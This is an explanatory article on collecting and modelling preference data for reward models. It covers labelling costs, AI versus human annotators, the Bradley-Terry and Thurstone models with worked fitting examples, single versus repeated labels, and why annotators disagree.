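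Cheap labels may be inaccurate. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and when people checked its labels, only 59% were correct overall and 56% on mathematics, where guessing would give 50%. The model tended to reward detail and style over correctness. Giving it the right answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised its overall accuracy to 68% and added only ¥0.03 per prompt, but someone has to supply those answers if the dataset lacks them, which adds to the fixed cost. Models have improved greatly since then, but a team still has to check whether its AI annotator is accurate enough for the task.

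Checking the results of AI labelling still takes human labels. Hakimi and colleagues got the best results on most of the classifiers they tested by having GPT-5.2 label about 25,000 comments for $28. They judged those results against 1,200 comments that people had labelled three or six times each. This test set took 4,350 of the project's 8,150 human labels, more than half. A team that used AI for all its training data would still need a similar test set. Replacing people with AI therefore makes $c$ very small in the cost formula but leaves part of the human labelling in $S$.

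The price gap matters most to small projects. For $1,000, Banerjee and colleagues could afford 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 AI ones. They trained three small models on each kind of data at a range of budgets, using direct preference optimization rather than a separate reward model. At every budget where they tried both, the AI data did at least as well as the human data. Most of the AI data's benefit came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and adding more helped little and sometimes did harm. Human data from HelpSteer3 overtook the AI data on chatbot responses for two of the three models, but only with $13,000 worth, and human data never matched the AI data on summaries.

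The AI-labeled data in the study also had different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. An AI judge scored the final models, and its scores may have been biased toward the kind of response that the AI annotator chose. The result is still a good reason for a team with a few hundred dollars to start with AI labels.

### Discarded labels and supplier contracts

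Suppose that a team throws away a fraction $d$ of its comparisons. The cost of each usable one is then

$$\frac{f + kc}{1-d}$$

so discarding a third of them raises the price by half. If the problem is an annotator rather than the comparison, the loss is smaller. The team can give the same two responses to someone else, and pays again only for the label.

Filtering out weak annotators more than doubled the price of labels in Hartmann's project, from $40.98 per hundred labels to $93.33 per hundred usable ones. Hartmann started with 41 crowd workers who said they had expertise in English, removed those who did worse than chance on the comments that needed context, and kept the more accurate half of the rest, which left 18. This strict filter relied on knowing the right answers. Preferences often have no right answer, so a team has to judge its annotators by their agreement with each other or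 with its own staff, and may remove people who simply have different tastes.

Large buyers usually pay a specialist supplier to recruit and manage annotators. Lambert describes a typical contract as costing about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. His RLHF Book calls that a smaller contract and describes one that runs for about six weeks. In the first weeks, the buyer and supplier are still working out the instructions and which labels are good enough. The buyer hopes to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If a $500,000 contract ran for six weeks and the buyer discarded the first two weekly batches, it would have paid $500,000 for four weeks of data. Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons the money buys, so the price per label can't be calculated.

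Suppliers often discount the first batches, which are also most likely to be discarded. A low opening price is therefore a poor guide to what usable labels will cost.

Suppliers can organize only so many good annotators, so even buyers with the money may have to wait. Lambert says suppliers favor well-known customers and those with large budgets. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which matters to universities and developers of open models. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

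A changing policy adds to the cost even when every label is good. If a team needs 10,000 comparisons of its current model's responses and trains three successive versions, it has to pay for 30,000 comparisons, although the older ones may still be of some use. Meta collected preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. The fixed cost recurs with each new set of responses, though the instructions and trained annotators can carry over. A team whose training is going badly may also reach the last weeks of a contract still paying people to compare responses from a model it has little confidence in.

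### A budget of $60,000

Suppose that a team has $60,000 left after paying for set-up. Each comparison has a fixed cost of $1 and each label costs $1, so the number of comparisons it can buy is

$$n = \frac{60{,}000}{1 + k}$$

where $k$ is the number of labels on each comparison.

| Labels per comparison | Cost of each comparison | Comparisons | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
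| 3 | $4 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 5 | $6 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

A dollar per label is within the range of published prices for labeling general chatbot responses. A dollar of fixed cost is reasonable if people write or carefully check the prompts, but far too high if a model generates everything.

The higher the fixed cost, the smaller the share of comparisons the team gives up for repeated labels. With a fixed cost of $1, going from one label to three halves the number of comparisons. If the fixed cost were almost zero, the same change would cut the number by two thirds, from about 60,000 to 20,000. At $5 it would cut the number by only a quarter, from 10,000 to 7,500, because most of the money would go on prompts and responses. Repeated labels are therefore relatively cheaper for carefully prepared expert tasks than for generated ones, though whether they are worth buying also depends on how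 often annotators make mistakes.

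## Turning choices into scores: the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry assumption, that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the score gap, follows from a simple picture of how people judge.

### A fixed score and a random error

Suppose that each response has a fixed score, $s_A$ for A and $s_B$ for B, which annotators perceive imprecisely. On a given occasion A seems to be worth $s_A + \varepsilon_A$ and B seems to be worth $s_B + \varepsilon_B$, where the errors $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are random and independent. The annotator picks whichever seems better, so A wins when

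$$s_A + \varepsilon_A > s_B + \varepsilon_B$$

The errors may come from one person wavering or from differences between people, and the algebra is the same either way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, take the second view. They assume each annotator has fixed biases and would always answer a given comparison the same way, so the randomness comes from not knowing which annotator will get it.

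The formula depends on how the errors are distributed. Bradley-Terry follows if they have a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error no larger than $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Its density looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

Write $\Delta$ for the score gap, $s_A - s_B$, and suppose that the error on A happens to be $x$. Then A wins if the error on B is below $x + \Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+\Delta)})$. Averaging this over all values of $x$, weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, gives

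$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\left(-e^{-x}\right)\exp\left(-e^{-x}e^{-\Delta}\right)dx$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ makes the integral easy:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is the logistic formula from the introduction.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a justification for the Gumbel distribution that Thompson and Singh offered in 1967. They assumed that an impression is made up of a great many small stimuli. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, the result is approximately Gumbel for many kinds of stimuli, whereas if the average determines it, the result is a normal distribution. Neither account obviously describes someone reading two explanations of a tax rule, and the formula is probably popular more for its convenience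 than for the psychology behind it.

Pairwise labels can't confirm that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. The Bradley-Terry formula requires only that the difference between two errors follow a logistic distribution, and *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that some stranger error distributions also have this property. Distinguishing the Gumbel from these requires choices among three or more items.

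The size of the annotators' errors sets the unit of the scores. If a team switches to annotators whose errors are twice as large, a score gap of 2 shrinks to 1, and the better response wins 73% of the time instead of 88%, even though the responses haven't changed. A score gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, which isn't quite the same as how much better that response is.

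The model also assumes that errors have the same spread for every response, which is doubtful if some prompts ask for arithmetic and others for an essay. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and trains a reward model to predict a distribution of quality for each response instead of a single score. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel with the same spread.

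### Gaussian errors and Thurstone's model

Thurstone, whose 1927 work came before all of this, assumed Gaussian errors. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two independent errors has variance $2\sigma^2$, and

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone made this choice tentatively. In a passage that Yellott quotes, he suggested trying triangular and other distributions, and thought that an experiment settling the matter might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. He was unlikely to think of the Gumbel, which statisticians began to notice only in 1928.

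This turned out to matter less than he hoped. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a table showing that the two models make almost the same predictions for pairs, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The table below puts both on one scale by dividing the Bradley-Terry gap by 1.7 before applying $\Phi$.

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry: A wins | Thurstone: A wins |
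|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The two models' probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point, but the relative difference can be large for upsets. At a gap of 5, the worse response wins about one label in 150 under Bradley-Terry and one in 600 under Thurstone. Detecting this difference would take thousands of labels on very lopsided pairs, and if annotators click the wrong button even 1% of the time, their errors would hide it. For a team building a reward model, the choice between the two is mostly a matter of convenience.

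### Luce's choice rule

Luce reached the same formula without any hidden errors. He began with a condition on the choices themselves, that the relative chances of choosing A or B shouldn't depend on what else is on offer. If this holds, each item has a positive weight $\pi$, and the chance of choosing an item is its share of the total weight:

$$P(A \text{ from } A, B, C) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \pi_C}$$

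When A and B are the only options, the probability of choosing A is $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$. Setting $\pi = e^{s}$ and dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_A}$ gives the logistic formula again.

Odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model because the odds of choosing one response over another are the ratio of their weights. If annotators choose A over B by four to one and B over C by two to one, the model predicts that they will choose A over C by eight to one. Real preferences needn't follow this rule, and the later section on disagreement discusses what the fitted scores mean when they don't.

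The standard objection to Luce's condition concerns near-copies. Suppose annotators choose a formal answer and a friendly one equally often, and someone adds a second friendly answer that differs from the first only by a comma. Luce's rule gives each of the three a third of the choices, so the formal answer drops from a half to a third. But annotators would presumably still choose the formal answer about half the time and split the rest between the two friendly ones. This is a problem for models of rankings and of best-of-N choices, but it doesn't arise when annotators see only two responses.

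Yellott found a milder condition that gives the same result. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is offered ten identical cups of each instead of one, the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models that add an independent random error to each option's fixed score, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this. The largest of ten Gumbel errors is also a Gumbel error, shifted up by $\log 10$. All three drinks get the same shift, so the choice probabilities don't change.

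### The likelihood and its gradient

In practice the labels are known and the scores aren't. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If the annotator chose response $c_i$ and rejected response $r_i$ in label $i$, and the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{c_i} - s_{r_i})}}$$

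To see how to improve a set of scores, take one label and let $p$ be the probability that the current scores give to what the annotator actually chose. Differentiating that label's term gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{c_i}} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{r_i}} = -(1-p)$$

Each label pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the scores had implied for the opposite choice. The push is 0.05 if the scores implied a 95% probability of the choice that was made, and 0.95 if they implied 5%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The winner gains as many points as the loser gives up, and an upset moves more points than an expected result.

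Adding up all the labels that involve A gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_A} = \text{A's observed wins} - \text{A's expected wins}$$

At the maximum this is zero for every item, so the fitted scores predict exactly the number of wins each item had.

### Three responses and thirty labels

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and each pair gets ten labels. A beats B in 8 of them, B beats C in 7, and A beats C in 9. In total, A has 17 wins, B has 9 and C has 4.

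If all three scores start at 0, the model predicts that each response will win 10 of its 20 comparisons. The gradient is then $17 - 10 = 7$ for A, $9 - 10 = -1$ for B and $4 - 10 = -6$ for C. B's score falls slightly at first because its losses to A outnumber its wins over C, but C's score falls much further, so B moves ahead of C.

With C fixed at 0, the scores that make all the gradients vanish solve

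$$10\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + 10\,\sigma(s_A) = 17$$

$$10\,\sigma(s_B - s_A) + 10\,\sigma(s_B) = 9$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The solution is about 0.84 for B and 2.22 for A. The next table compares the predictions with the labels, and includes a Thurstone fit to the same data.

| Result | Observed wins out of 10 | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 7.98 | 7.93 |
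| B over C | 7 | 6.98 | 6.92 |
| A over C | 9 | 9.02 | 9.06 |

The Bradley-Terry totals match the labels: 7.98 + 9.02 = 17 for A, 2.02 + 6.98 = 9 for B, and 0.98 + 3.02 = 4 for C. The individual pairs are slightly off because the model has only two adjustable numbers to fit three results. The first two rows of labels imply odds of A over C of $\frac{8}{2} \times \frac{7}{3}$, or about 9.3 to 1, while the observed odds are 9 to 1. The fitted odds are in between, at about 9.2 to 1. Thurstone's model gives B and A scores of 0.50 and 1.32 when the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying these scores by 1.7 gives 0.85 and 2.24, almost the Bradley-Terry values.

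The predicted and observed results for each pair won't always match this closely. If the number of comparisons per pair stays the same, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins. Suppose A had instead beaten B 7 times and C all 10 times, and B had beaten C 6 times. The totals would still be 17, 9 and 4, so the scores would be identical, and the model would predict 8 wins for A over B instead of the actual 7. Checking the fit therefore requires comparing predictions with results pair by pair, because the totals match automatically.

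No general formula gives the scores directly, but simple repetition finds them. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, starts with any positive weights and updates them one at a time. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the current weights give to that result, the update is

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,(1 - p_{ij})}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}$$

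All the weights start at 1, so A's new weight is $(8 \times 0.5 + 9 \times 0.5)/(2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5) = 8.5/1.5$, or about 5.67. B's update then uses that value, and C's uses both new values. The scores below are the logarithms of the weights after each full round, with C's score subtracted. The middle columns show Zermelo's older method.

| Round | A, Zermelo | B, Zermelo | A, Newman | B, Newman |
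|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 2.02 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.94 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.92 | 2.21 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 0.84 |

Both methods reach the same scores. In Newman's tests on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took about 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's method can fail to converge if it updates all the weights at once, particularly when the items fall into two groups and nearly all comparisons are between the groups.

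The example has no ties. The simplest way to include them is to count each tie as half a win for each response. Newman also describes an extension by Davidson that gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two scores are equal. If evenly matched responses tie a third of the time, a pair with a score gap of 2 ties about a quarter of the time. The odds of winning rather than losing still depend on the gap exactly as in Bradley-Terry, so if Davidson's extension is right, dropping ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, doesn't distort the gaps.

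### What the labels leave undetermined

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Scores of 0, 0.84 and 2.22 fit the thirty labels as well as 10, 10.84 and 12.22. To settle on one set, statisticians either fix one item's score at 0 or make the scores add up to 0. In the example, the second method gives −1.02 for C, −0.18 for B and 1.20 for A.

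Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the labels leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt's scores. If an answer about tax scores 3 and a poem scores 2, the labels give no evidence that the answer is better than the poem.

The same thing happens within a single list if the comparisons don't link all the items. Suppose annotators compare A, B and C with one another, and D with E, but never compare items across the two groups. Adding 5 to the scores of both D and E leaves every prediction about the observed pairs unchanged, so the labels don't determine D's score relative to A's. One comparison between the groups would link them, but the gap between their scores still wouldn't have a finite estimate. If A beats D, the likelihood keeps rising as the first group's scores move further above the second's.

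In a 1957 paper, L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for maximum likelihood to have a finite solution. However the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. The best scores are then unique, apart from the added constant.

### When one response wins every time

Ford's condition most often fails when one item wins every comparison. In the example, A might instead win all ten comparisons with B and all ten with C, while B still beats C 7 times out of 10. With B at 0.85 and C at 0, a score of 5 for A gives its twenty wins a joint probability of 80%. A score of 10 raises this to 99.8%, and a score of 20 raises it further. The gradient for A shrinks as its score rises but never reaches zero, so the score a program reports for A depends on when the program stops.

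Perfect records are common when labels are few. A response with a true 90% chance of winning each comparison will win ten out of ten about 35% of the time, even though its true score is only 2.2 higher than its opponent's.

The usual fix is to add a mild assumption that extreme scores are unlikely. Newman's version in effect gives every item two imaginary comparisons with an average item, one won and one lost. No item then has a perfect record, and every item is linked to the same average one. In the changed example, the scores become 3.57 for A and 0.72 for B, with C at 0. B's lead over C shrinks from 0.85 to 0.72 because the imaginary results pull all the scores towards the middle. A's score is now finite, but its exact size comes largely from the imaginary loss, since the labels alone show only that it is high. Fang and colleagues mention another common option, a penalty on the squares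 of the scores, which has a similar effect.

### How much information a label carries

The slope of the logistic curve is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that A wins. For an evenly matched pair, the slope is 0.25, so raising the score gap by 0.1 raises A's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. When A has a 90% chance of winning, the slope is 0.09, and the same increase in the gap adds only about 0.9 points.

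The same quantity measures how much one label reveals about the size of the gap. Statisticians call it the Fisher information, and it adds up over independent labels. With $n$ labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap (its typical error from chance) is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

Reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes 100 labels for an evenly split pair, about 280 for a 90–10 pair, and about 2,500 for a 99–1 pair, where each label provides only about 0.01 units of Fisher information.

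Evenly matched pairs are still harder to put in order. Labels on a 90–10 pair measure the score gap less precisely, but the gap is large enough that the order is clear after a few labels. For the estimated gap to be twice its standard error, a 90–10 pair needs about 9 labels and a 55–45 pair needs about 400. Which comparisons are worth buying therefore depends on whether a team wants accurate score gaps or just the right order.

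Labels on other pairs also help when the items are linked. In the three-response example, the ten direct labels on B and C give a total information of about 2.11 on the gap between them. Knowing how far A is above each of them also shows how far apart they are, so the twenty labels that involve A add 0.57, less than three more direct labels would. This lowers the standard error of B's score from 0.69 to 0.61, which is still large compared with the score of 0.84, so the thirty labels aren't enough to be confident that B is better than C.

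### Ranking a fixed list

For a list of $N$ items, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $N \log N$. Sun and colleagues give the intuition that a standard sorting method would need that many on average even if every comparison were correct.

Another reason is that every item has to appear at least once. If a team draws $m$ pairs at random from $N$ items, the chance that a particular item never comes up is about $e^{-2m/N}$, so the expected number of missing items is $Ne^{-2m/N}$. This falls to one when

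$$m = \frac{N}{2}\log N$$

For 427 items, that is about 1,300 comparisons. With fewer, some items will probably have no label, and no fitting method can place them.

Until recently, the number of comparisons proven to be enough was larger than this minimum. Sun and colleagues cite $N \log^3 N$ as the best guarantee they knew of, which for 427 items is about 95,000, compared with 2,600 for $N \log N$. (Both figures omit a constant multiplier.) Fang and colleagues report later proofs that order $N \log N$ random comparisons are enough for maximum likelihood too. These proofs assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Tennis players mostly face others of their own era, and data clustered like this needs more comparisons, or at least better-chosen ones.

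Arena's public leaderboard has far more data than this. Its items are chatbots, so the list is short and each item can be compared with others many times. The 2024 version that Sun and colleagues describe had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, an average of about 43,000 appearances per model. Bradley-Terry summarises 90,951 possible pairings with 426 free numbers, and there are enough votes to estimate all 426.

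Even so, the leaders are hard to separate. The top model had 1,527 points and the next had 1,520. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 7-point lead gives the top model a 51% chance of winning a vote. If voters compared only these two models, the lead would reach twice its standard error after nearly 10,000 votes.

Preference data for a reward model is at the other extreme. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, as Fang and colleagues count it, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, so each response appears only once. Scoring each response separately, as an item in a fixed list, would take on the order of 4 million comparisons, including comparisons between responses to different prompts. In the actual data, each response has either won or lost its only comparison and has no link to a third response. Separate scores for these responses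 would all be infinite, so a reward model has to compute its scores from the text.

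## One label per comparison or several

Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four, but an experiment in *ResponseRank* (2025) used one randomly chosen label per comparison to imitate how teams normally collect data.

The main reason to collect one label per comparison is price. If a language model writes the prompts and responses, a second label on an old comparison costs about as much as a first label on a new one. The new comparison also adds a new prompt and two new responses, while a second label usually just repeats the first. This argument is weaker when comparisons are expensive to prepare. It also accounts only for a second label's value in correcting the first, but repeated labels can reveal things about the annotators that no number of single labels can.

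### What $60,000 buys

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, annotators pick it 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators then agree on 62.5% of comparisons ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), which is close to the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so under the same assumptions each would be right about 84% of the time.

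A majority of three is right if all three annotators are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.75$ this is 84.4%, and the same calculation for a majority of five gives 89.6%.

A team can weigh fewer, better labels against more, worse ones by scoring each label +1 if it favours the better response and −1 if it doesn't. If a label favours the better response with probability $p$, the average score is $2p-1$, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for coin flips. Chance variation in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if $2p-1$ halves, the team needs four times as many labels to compensate. A rough measure of the signal in $n$ labelled comparisons is therefore $n(2p-1)^2$.

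The table applies this to the $60,000 budget from the section on costs, with labels at $1 each. For example, with one label and a fixed cost of $1 per comparison, the team gets 30,000 comparisons, and $30{,}000 \times 0.5^2 = 7{,}500$.

| Labels per comparison | Majority is right | Signal, fixed cost $1 | Signal, fixed cost $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 7,090 | 5,670 |
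| 5 | 89.6% | 6,290 | 5,390 |

One label per comparison is slightly better when the fixed cost is $1, and three labels are better when it is $2. The break-even fixed cost is about $1.25. It rises to about $4.10 with annotators who are right 90% of the time, because the extra votes correct fewer mistakes. It falls with very poor annotators, but never below 60 cents.

Buying all three labels at once is wasteful, though, because the third can't change the majority when the first two agree. If the team buys a third only after a disagreement, it gets the same majority from an average of 2.375 labels per comparison. The signal rises to about 8,400 with a fixed cost of $1 and 6,480 with a fixed cost of $2, so repeated labels now give more signal than single labels in both cases.

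These results assume that annotators' mistakes are independent. Suppose that 20% of comparisons mislead every annotator, perhaps because one response states a falsehood confidently, and that annotators are right 93.75% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 75% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 79% of the time, and no number of votes can raise that above 80%. Single labels are then the better choice at both fixed costs, even compared with buying a third vote only when the first two disagree. The measure also does not count the benefit of variety, which is another reason to label new comparisons.

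### Keeping the vote counts

A majority vote discards the margin. With annotators who are right 75% of the time, a 3–0 result is right 96% of the time, while a 2–1 result is right 75% of the time, the same as a single label. At a fixed cost of $1, weighting each result by its reliability during training raises the signal for three labels from 7,090 to about 7,770, which is higher than the signal for single labels.

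Majority labels also exaggerate the score gap. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the Bradley-Terry gap is $\log 3$, or 1.10. If each label is instead the majority vote of three annotators, A wins 84.4% of the time and the reward model learns a gap of 1.69. The order is still correct, but the gap no longer corresponds to the share of annotators who prefer A.

The simplest way to keep the vote counts is to treat every vote as a separate training example. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) mathematically compares using all the labels with using only the majority label. A method that uses all the labels learns faster if its assumptions about how people answer are right, or if it can learn how they answer. Learning from majority labels is slower, but it is more reliable when those assumptions are wrong.

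Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label may bring little practical gain for reward models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry reward models either on majority labels or on all the separate votes. The models trained on majority labels predicted 66.3% of individual annotators' choices on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for those trained on all the votes. With 500 test comparisons in each collection, these differences are too small to favour either method. Training on separate votes did make the reward model less confident. On MultiPref comparisons where the annotators agreed, its average confidence in its own choice was 67%, compared with 79% after training on majority labels.

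### Experiments with a fixed budget

The experiments that hold the budget constant come from classification, where the right answers are known. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated ten labellers and a budget of 15,000 labels. Collecting five votes per image covered 3,000 images, with an error rate of 0.86%. The paper's own method collects labels for an image only until confidence in the answer is high enough, which saves labels for the same reason as asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree. This method labelled about 50% more images in one setting and 23% more in another.

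*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared cheap, unreliable labels at 10 cents each with good ones at $1, on five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less. A mixture worked best between $256 and about $1,000, and above that only good labels were worth buying. Since repeated votes can turn cheap labels into a good one, the result suggests labeling many comparisons once on a small budget and moving to several votes per comparison as the budget grows. The dollar thresholds probably don't carry over to preferences, because these models had learned nearly all they could from about a thousand good labels.

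Nobody seems to have published an equal-cost test of single versus repeated labels on preference comparisons. The nearest evidence comes from NVIDIA, which used one annotator per response for its first HelpSteer collection and at least three for HelpSteer2. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each dataset. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score, the model trained on HelpSteer got 66.1% and the one trained on HelpSteer2 got 88.8%. HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, responses from stronger models and a better annotation process, so the repeated labels can't explain the whole improvement.

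### How the collections treat disagreement

For HelpSteer2, three annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. NVIDIA and its supplier, Scale AI, kept the three ratings that agreed most, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others, and clarified the instructions. They then dropped about a tenth of the samples because the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations.

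HelpSteer3-Preference followed a similar procedure with direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most about the strength of the preference, and dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. They also dropped it if any annotator answered that neither response was valid.

MultiPref keeps all four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. Annotators could answer that the responses were tied. After removing some comparisons by length, *ResponseRank* found that about 26% of the remaining labels were ties.

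The published agreement figures all use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Collection | What the annotators judged | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of each response | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, ratings converted to preferences | The difference between two ratings | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Which response is better | – | 0.878 |
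| HelpSteer3-Preference | Which response is better | – | 0.890 |
| MultiPref | Which response is better | 0.268 | – |

In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness had already reached 0.706 before NVIDIA dropped any samples. Some of that rise comes from clearer instructions and better annotators, and some from keeping only the three ratings that agree most. If five annotators each had to choose A or B, at least three would always choose the same response, so a team that kept three matching votes would see perfect agreement even if the annotators had flipped coins. The effect is weaker on the real scales, which have more than two points, but a kappa of 0.89 after filtering still doesn't mean that two new annotators would agree that well.

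Discarding disagreement removes careless mistakes, but also close calls and minority opinions. Suppose four annotators prefer a detailed recipe and one prefers a short one. Keeping the three labels that agree most makes the preference look unanimous, and the reward model's training data then contains no evidence that some people want the short recipe.

### Why annotators disagree

How much is lost depends on whether the discarded labels were mistakes. To find out, Zhang and colleagues examined the unfiltered labels of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators favoured different responses, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% and 15% respectively, each of the two responses had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

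The researchers read 100 of these comparisons from each collection to draw up a list of causes. Three of the researchers then judged 50 more from each collection, sometimes giving several causes for the same comparison.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
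| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other answered in 53 words that it depended on the person. In HelpSteer2, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user's input. In each case, an annotator could reasonably prefer either response.

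Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotator error. Their evidence shows that reasonable people could disagree about these responses, but they inferred the causes from the text, without asking the annotators to explain their choices or judge the same comparison again. Someone who chose the 53-word answer may always prefer short answers, or may have had no real preference and might have chosen differently the next day. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

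### What a 50–50 split can mean

With one label per comparison, a team can't see disagreement. Every comparison looks like a 1–0 win, whether 51% or 99% of people would have chosen the winning response. A reward model can learn from similar comparisons that some kinds of choice are hard to predict, but it can't learn why.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that several labels from different people aren't enough either. Suppose that a large number of anonymous annotators split evenly between A and B. Each of them might give a different answer on another day. Half may always choose A and half always B. Or none of them may have a preference, and they pick at random because the form requires a choice. The forced-choice labels look the same in all three cases.

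Researchers can distinguish the three cases by asking the same annotator twice and by letting annotators abstain.

| Reason for the split | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator gives two different answers | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two stable camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Most real comparisons will be a mixture. To measure the stable part, count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, so that each annotator has a personal average on a given comparison. Let $\tau$ be the variance of these averages across annotators. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two annotators disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one annotator gives two different answers, then

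$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

If different annotators disagree 40% of the time and contradict themselves 15% of the time, 25 of the 40 percentage points come from stable differences between people. The other 15 come from wavering or from forced choices between responses that seem equally good. An abstain option helps distinguish these two causes.

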